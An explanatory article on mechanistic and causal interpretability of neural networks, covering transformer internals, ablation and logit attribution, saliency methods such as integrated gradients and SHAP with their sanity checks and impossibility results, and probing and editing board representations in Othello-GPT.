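# Mechanistic and causal interpretability methods for deep neural networks

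## Neural networks and what it means to explain their computation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. A short piece of ordinary code specifies the arithmetic, such as multiplying inputs by weights, adding the products, and replacing negative results with zero. The weights determine what this arithmetic computes, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions of them.

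A neural network's weights start out random, and a training procedure then adjusts them. The procedure gives the network an example, such as a stretch of text without its next word, and measures the error in the network's guess. It calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to match, and repeats this with the next example. Engineers write the procedure and pick the examples, but nobody writes the algorithm that the trained weights carry out. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Anyone who has the model can print every weight and intermediate result, but they can't tell from the printout what the numbers mean.

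Interpretability research tries to find out how neural networks work, and mechanistic interpretability is the part that studies the computation itself. Testing a network's outputs cannot replace this, because two networks can give the same answers on every test while one follows a rule that works on new inputs and the other relies on a shortcut that fails on them.

### One sentence through a transformer

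The networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital city of France is", a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, so this sentence might split into six tokens, one per word. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. Small models use a few hundred numbers per token, and large ones use up to tens of thousands.

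This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The model now passes through its layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Both compute something from the stream and add the result to it. If h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the outputs of that layer's two blocks, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

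No block overwrites the residual stream, but a later block can cancel an earlier block's contribution by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

Without attention, the six positions would never affect one another. An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. From the stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the match scores into shares that sum to one. It then averages the values according to those shares, multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the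 result to the current stream. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and the values and final matrix determine what information the head moves and in what form it arrives. In the example, a head at "is" could give most of its attention to "France" and copy a representation of the country into the stream at the last position.

The feed-forward block handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, typically producing four times as many numbers as the stream has, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each, such as setting negatives to zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the stream's size. Each intermediate number corresponds to one neuron. Because of the nonlinear step, a neuron can respond to a combination, such as "France" together with "capital city", and add something to the stream that makes "Paris" more likely. An activation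 is any number or vector that the network computes along the way. Activations change from one sentence to the next, while weights stay the same.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results). Each dot product is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, and the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. This account leaves out a rescaling step before each block and how the model encodes word order.

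### Removing one part and watching a logit

Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the logit as one term for the original token vector plus one for every attention and feed-forward block. Direct logit attribution reads off the term for a single component. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this method as a measure of the component's direct effect on the output.

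An invented model small enough to check by hand shows how this works. It has a stream of two numbers, one attention head and then one feed-forward block. At the last position, the token vector is (0, 1), the head adds (2, 0) and the feed-forward block adds (1, 1), which makes (3, 2). The stored vector for "Paris" is (2, 1) and the one for "Rome" is (1, 2), so the logit of "Paris" is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 and that of "Rome" is 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, to see what changes. The table shows results for the intact model and for three ways of ablating the head, assuming "Paris" and "Rome" are the only tokens.

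| Run | Final stream | "Paris" logit | "Rome" logit | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | (3, 2) | 8 | 7 | 73% |
| Head set to zero, feed-forward output unchanged | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | 27% |
| Head set to its average, feed-forward output unchanged | (2.5, 2) | 7 | 6.5 | 62% |
| Head set to zero, feed-forward block runs again | (2, 2) | 6 | 6 | 50% |

Zeroing the head changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". It lowers the logit of "Paris" by 4 and that of "Rome" by 2, so part of the head's effect is to favour both cities. For this reason, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recommends tracking the difference between two logits, which here goes from +1 to −1.

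Zero is also an arbitrary value. The later parts of a network may never have received it in training, and the output may get worse for that reason alone. The third row therefore replaces the head's output with its average over similar prompts, taken here to be (1.5, 0). The effect shrinks because most of the head's output was the same for every country. But an average can also be unlike any output the component really produces. If the real outputs all lie on a circle, for example, their mean lies in the empty centre. Researchers can avoid this by inserting the value from a run on another prompt, which is the idea behind activation patching.

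The last row is the closest to a real experiment. The feed-forward block takes the head's output as input, so removing the head changes what the block computes, here from (1, 1) to (2, 1), which makes up for half of what was lost. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on real models in which later components partly compensated for ablated attention heads, by amounts that varied from input to input. A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component was doing little.

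### Features and circuits

Ablation shows that a part matters, but to say what the part does, researchers need names for what its activations represent. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the activations represent. For the token "dog", Rai and colleagues give "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as examples. A vector of a thousand activations can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is often a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. When the direction runs along one axis, the feature corresponds to a single neuron.

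The definition of a feature is not settled. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) considers several. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat". Limiting features to properties that people can articulate would exclude anything a network represents that humans have no concept for. Olah leans towards defining features as the "independent units" into which a network's representation decomposes, but admits that this is fuzzier. Barez and colleagues add a practical requirement that a feature's activation should predict the presence of a concept, and that changing the activation should change behaviour related to that concept.

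A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. In *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, the nodes of a circuit are features and its edges are the weights between them. Later work on transformers often uses whole attention heads or feed-forward blocks as nodes. The best-known small example is a circuit that continues repeated text, which Elhage and colleagues found in models with only attention layers. For example, a text might contain "Mr Dursley", split into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reach "Mr D" again. At the first "urs", one head writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to the first "urs" and raises the logit of that token. The induction head needs the earlier head's output, which fits the finding that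 induction heads form only in models with at least two attention layers.

### Three questions and three kinds of evidence

Someone who asks why a model answered "Paris" may want to know which parts of the input mattered. Feature attribution methods score each word, or each pixel of an image, for its contribution to the output. The person may instead want to know what information is present at some point inside the network. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a property, such as the continent the country is on, from the activations. Both questions can be answered well without explaining how the network computes its answer. Many different computations could produce a high score for "France", and a probe may well find "Europe" in the activations when nothing later in the network uses it. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models that encode grammatical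 properties their task doesn't require. They also describe a parallel in the human brain, where many visual areas carry information about an object's category but only some of them predict how people categorise it.

A successful probe is evidence of correlation, but sometimes it does not reflect anything the network learned. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall that many early probes lacked proper controls and so seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares mistaking readable information for mechanism to the "dead salmon effect", named after a brain-scanning study in which uncorrected statistics showed apparent activity in a dead salmon.

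Intervening on a network supports stronger claims about its computation than observing it does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, this supports only the claim that refusal is readable there, since an earlier layer may represent some other concept that drives both those activations and the refusal. If researchers replace the activations and the rate of refusal changes, they have shown that this layer affects refusal under the conditions they tested. Other mechanisms may also be involved, and the one they found may not hold up against new jailbreaks, which are prompts devised to get around refusals. Even a correct finding that a particular change would have made the model refuse one jailbroken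 prompt does not carry over to other prompts without an account of the structure behind it.

Interventions also leave open what a component does. In an example from Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, yet birds that lose the region permanently soon sing again. The song breaks down because the sudden silencing disturbs other regions downstream. Hu and colleagues argue that to identify a component's role, researchers should state the operation they think it performs and use that to predict where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

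An account of a mechanism can earn trust by correctly predicting what a model does in new cases. The induction account implies that a model should continue a repeated string even if the string is nonsense that never appeared in training. For small circuits, the test can go further, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. A prominent example is the set of neurons that detect curved edges in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues found from the weights that each of these neurons combines simpler curve detectors, with strong positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve and inhibition from detectors of the opposite orientation. *Curve Circuits* (2021) then describes an artificial network with weights set by hand on this principle, whose neurons respond much as the original ones do across a range of radii and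 orientations. Such a match is hard to achieve by luck, but it is approximate, and *Zoom In* notes that the original neurons have many smaller weights whose role remains unknown.

### Where the field and its name come from

Researchers tried to look inside neural networks long before the transformer. Barez and colleagues start their history with Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in 1986 that networks can learn distributed representations, in which many units together represent a concept. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced how the internal state of a small recurrent network, a type that reads a sentence one word at a time, changed with each word. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier in 2014 and found edge detectors in its early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Soon afterwards Andrej Karpathy and others inspected the units of recurrent networks by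 hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published from 2020 on. Interpretability in computer vision then mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a classification. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from work on saliency maps. Researchers came to describe the new approach as reverse engineering. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare a network to a compiled program, the machine-readable form of software, which no longer contains the names its programmer gave to things. The weights correspond to the instructions and the neurons to unnamed variables. Elhage and colleagues based their definition of the field on the same comparison. Usage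 has since loosened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current senses of "mechanistic", from a strict one that requires a causal claim to a loose one that covers all AI interpretability research. They add that researchers working on language had been probing and ablating networks for years before the new name reached them.

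## Heat maps for an image classifier

An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and computes a logit for each label it can give. Suppose "fireboat" gets the highest logit for a photograph. Feature attribution gives each pixel a score for that logit, and drawing the scores as colours over the photograph makes a heat map, or saliency map. The map shows whether the boat or the water around it scored highest. The many methods for computing these scores can produce very different maps of the same photograph.

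### From the gradient to integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay the same. In a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every input. A neural network's gradient differs from image to image and is accurate only for very small changes to the given image.

The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because a small change in x doesn't affect the output, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

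Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by the distance the pixel has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the path's length is 2, so the integrated gradient is 1.

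Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, and if the scores don't add up to roughly this difference, more calculations are needed. Completeness doesn't determine which baseline to use, and the choice affects the scores. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black cat's fur gets a score of zero even if the classifier relies on it.

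### Shapley values and SHAP

Another way to divide up the output is to use Shapley values, which come from game theory and split a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the method starts with all features missing, adds them one at a time and records how much each addition changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders.

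Suppose a model outputs min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and a missing feature counts as 0. If x₁ is added first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ raises it to 1. If x₂ is added first, x₁ raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/2. Integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other seems somewhat subjective.

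Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on this idea. For a model with M features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of other features, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only these scores have all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. A missing feature scores zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score does not fall.

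The proof assumes a particular way for the model to handle missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that uniqueness proofs for integrated gradients have a similar gap, because each fixes the path in advance. SHAP is also hard to compute exactly, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. The software therefore works from a sample of the sets, and for images it usually hides whole patches rather than single pixels. An image with half its patches hidden may also be unlike anything in the network's training data.

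### Shortcuts that attributions brought to light

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for questions with numeric answers. But "charles" pushed the network toward predicting a yes/no answer, as in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish. Although a name has no bearing on the type of answer, a test set from the same source as the training data could easily contain the same coincidence and hide the shortcut.

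They also found a flaw in a chemistry network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers then found that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so certain atoms could only contribute identically. This case is the stronger of the two because the researchers confirmed the suspected flaw by checking the design. Doctors would like a similar warning about a classifier that predicts disease from a watermark on an X-ray.

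### Randomising the network

The output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model, can look as convincing as a heat map that highlights the object in a photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they progressively replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the last layer to the first, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled image labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

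The plain gradient passed the layer-randomisation test, as did Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

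With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value. But the signs of the scores changed almost at once. With signs included, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero (1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). A person looking only at the map's brightness would miss this change.

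In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise one of the two main objections to the tests, arguing that the results depend on the choice of images. If a picture contains a single centred digit, a correct map highlights the digit, but a map from a random network may highlight it too. They built pictures that paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and trained a network to label only the first. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so the method passed the test.

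Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measurement itself. They prove that a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score on a common measure of similarity between maps, because its maps never resemble one another. They also point out that randomising the later layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of smooth lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave the patch blank before and after randomisation. In their experiments, guided backpropagation predicted which regions would change the output when blurred better than the gradient and integrated gradients did.

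These objections weaken the test as a way to rank methods, but a map that stays the same when every layer is randomised still cannot be evidence of what the network learned. Researchers still use the check. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies it to Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, on a classifier of crop diseases. When only the final layer was randomised, the new maps' correlation with the originals was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. When the whole network was randomised, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.18. *FedXCrop* counts this as a partial failure for SmoothGrad, though Binder and colleagues' argument implies that some of the similarity after randomising only the final layer is to be expected.

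### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen these methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy as a factor for the refusal and another counted it as a factor against it.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on several kinds of data. For photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. The correlation was 0.90 between a version of SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Both methods alter the image and score patches instead of pixels, so they may agree because their designs are similar. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations,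 in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because any of them is wrong. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient of 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change, and the integrated gradient of 1 correctly describes the difference from the baseline. A user who does not know what each method measures will see a contradiction. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, but the added agreement would not make any of them more accurate.

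### What complete methods cannot guarantee

Users often read a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that this inference is unsafe for a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. The basic problem arises even with a single input. Suppose one model outputs x/2, while another model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 2. Both models output 0 at the baseline of x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

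The theorem covers every method that is complete and also linear, meaning that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with suitable straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

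Under these assumptions, for any two local behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, there is a model that shows the first and a model that shows the second, and both get identical scores. So no rule for inferring a model's local behaviour from the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did clearly better on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. However, the image tests concerned single pixels, while people usually look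 at whole regions of a heat map.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature and running the model again. They calculate that, for a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect dependence on the watermark more than 90% of the time without false alarms. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry almost the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to differ between models.

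### Attribution for language models

In a language model, these methods score tokens instead of pixels. SHAP takes a lot of computation on long texts, as *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, while integrated gradients needs only repeated gradient calculations. Researchers usually judge the results by deleting tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) runs such tests on six models. Removing a good method's top-ranked tokens should quickly lower the model's score for its response, and keeping only those tokens should nearly preserve that score. However, a method can do better on these tests simply because the altered prompt retains more of the text, so *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares methods at equal amounts of retained text.

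*DMDIntel* (2026) reports that on a dataset of hate speech, integrated gradients concentrate on a few toxic keywords and overlook words whose importance depends on context. But masking those keywords sharply reduced the models' accuracy, so the narrow maps may accurately reflect models that rely on keywords.

Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for triage, debugging and a first audit of a model, but insufficient where safety depends on knowing the internal computation. Researchers also apply the same mathematics inside the network, for example to estimate the effects of activation patching with little compute or to draw attribution graphs.

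In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked how well such internal scores match the effects of real interventions. They used 116 features from the language model GPT-2 Small, found with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many simpler parts. They trained a probe to tell from these features whether a film review was positive, and scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output. Then they strengthened each feature in the language model and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

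The rankings from SHAP and two gradient methods correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. They did not predict the direction of the effects. Part of the gap may arise because the scores explain the probe, and the language model does not necessarily use the features in the same way.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they would know which features had changed. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, this happened 52% of the time.

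## Board positions inside a network trained on Othello moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from where the new disc lands, so a reader has to replay the game to work out the position from a list of moves.

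Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and each of its 60 tokens stands for a square that players can fill. The researchers did not give it the rules or the layout of the board. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the model could learn which moves are legal but not which are good. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

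Memorising games cannot explain the network's low error rate. When Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data and retrained the network, its error rate was still only 0.02%. But the network might have relied on a long list of correlations between moves, without representing the board.

### Reading a square from the activations

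To look for the board, Li and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream. A linear probe takes the stream x after some layer and gives probabilities for the three possible states of a square (black, white or empty):

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

W has three rows of 512 weights, one row per state. The dot product of a row with x is the score for that state. A short program replays the moves to determine the correct state. Training adjusts W to reduce the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct state, and leaves Othello-GPT's weights fixed. Li and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the examples and scored them on the other 20%.

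Even at the best layer, the linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. The researchers then tried a probe with one hidden layer, p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)). Its error rate was 1.7% on the trained network but above 25% on the random one. They concluded that the trained network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

However, a nonlinear probe can do some computation itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe computed the board from information about the moves. The result for the random network is evidence against this, because that network's activations also contain some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe recovered little of the board from them. But training could have made the information about the moves easier for a probe to use without producing a representation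 of the board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the current player, who changes with every move. A linear probe trained on these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with at most 75% at any layer using black and white labels.

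The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on a product, which a linear probe cannot compute. Let s be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when s × t = +1. A linear probe only adds up weighted inputs, and no weighted sum of s and t, even with a constant added, has the same sign as s × t in all four cases. The probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours would score about 75%.

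The network's coding suits the game because the rules are the same for both players, so one set of weights can serve both. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every second move, and so to one player's moves. They take the work as a warning about probing in general, since a label that seems natural to a person may not match what the network represents.

### Editing the board

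If the network uses this representation, changing it should change the predicted moves. Li and colleagues tested this by picking a square and a new state for it, and then adjusting the activations until the probe reported the new state:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss with the edited board as the correct answer, and α is the step size. This is the usual gradient descent step, applied to the activations instead of the weights. The researchers edited the residual stream at the latest move, in every layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers would otherwise still receive information from before the edit.

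The researchers scored each edit by counting the legal moves on the edited board, taking that many of the network's top predictions, and adding the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves they missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised the right moves for these boards, so the result is strong evidence that it computes its predictions from the represented position.

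Nanda and colleagues made the same edits by using the "mine" and "yours" directions to add one vector to the residual stream at each layer. Flipping a disc left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02.

Li and colleagues also used edits to make a heat map of the board. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of a chosen move fell. For the network trained on random games, the map highlighted the squares that made the move legal. But if a move traps discs along two lines, breaking one line leaves the move legal, so squares that matter can get low scores.

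### When the probe does the work

Most probing studies don't test their findings with such edits, and high probe accuracy alone can mislead. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with probes that predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them correctly only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

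| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their part of speech.

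This also shows a weakness of control tasks. A probe's score on random tags depends partly on how clearly the activations identify each word, not only on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method for this reason, after a probe that seemed highly selective by other measures scored 74% on random tags.

Researchers still use such controls, adapted to the shortcut they suspect a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To account for this, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat their controls.

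### Removing the information

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, which is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm about a deployed model. To test whether a model uses the information, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it and watched the model's behaviour. If w is the direction that a linear probe found for a property, the following step removes everything the activation vector h contains along it:

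h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

One step is rarely enough, because a new probe often finds the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

They applied this to BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words and normally gets about 57% of them right. After they removed information about part of speech, its accuracy fell to 33%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 55%, so the loss of dimensions explains little of the drop. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 86% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

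Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour may stay the same after removal because the model has a second copy of the information or another way to reach the answer. Removal can also damage other properties that share the same directions, so a change in behaviour may not mean that the model used the removed information. Elazar and colleagues edited only the final layer in these experiments, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

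### Features as directions

The "mine" and "yours" directions support the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In the strong version that Barez and colleagues describe, this is true of every feature, and an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction, and each α measures how strongly that feature is present for the input x. The sum can have more terms than the vector has dimensions, which is the idea behind superposition. The weak version is only that some features work this way. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a definition based on interventions, in which adding a feature's direction must make the corresponding attribute more probable in the output.

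The weak version has a lot of support. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites language models that represent places and dates linearly, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones across many topics.

The days of the week are a well-known exception to the strong version, and Barez and colleagues list them among the counterexamples. Engels and colleagues (2025) found language models that arrange the seven days roughly in a circle in two dimensions, with day k at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). Going forward two days means rotating by about 103 degrees, and Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Adding one vector is enough to flip an Othello disc, but no single vector can move every day forward. A linear probe would not reveal this difference, because each day lies furthest out in its own direction, so the probe could pick out all seven.

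Whether a feature counts as linear also depends on how researchers define the feature. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects, so it represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. Similarly, Othello-GPT has a linear representation of "mine" but not of "black".

### One board or many local rules

Later studies found representations of the board in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and used a method that needs no labelled positions to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained new networks on Othello and several variants, and repeated the linear probing and the edits.

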